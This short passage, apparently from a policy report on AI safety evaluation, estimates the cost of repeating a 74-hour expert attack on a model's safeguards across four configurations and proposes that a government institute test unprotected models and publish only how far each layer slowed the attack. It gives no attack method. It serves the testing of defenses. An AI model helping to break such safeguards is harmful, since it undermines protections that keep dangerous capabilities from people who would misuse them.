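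The last row costs the most because it needs skilled people. Repeating Trajectory Labs' 74-hour attack on Fable 5.1 for four configurations would take about 300 hours, or $60,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. A company could limit this to one dangerous subject per release and use automated attackers for the other subjects. Results from attacks on unprotected models are also the most sensitive on the list, so a government institute could do this testing and publish only how much each layer lengthened the attack.
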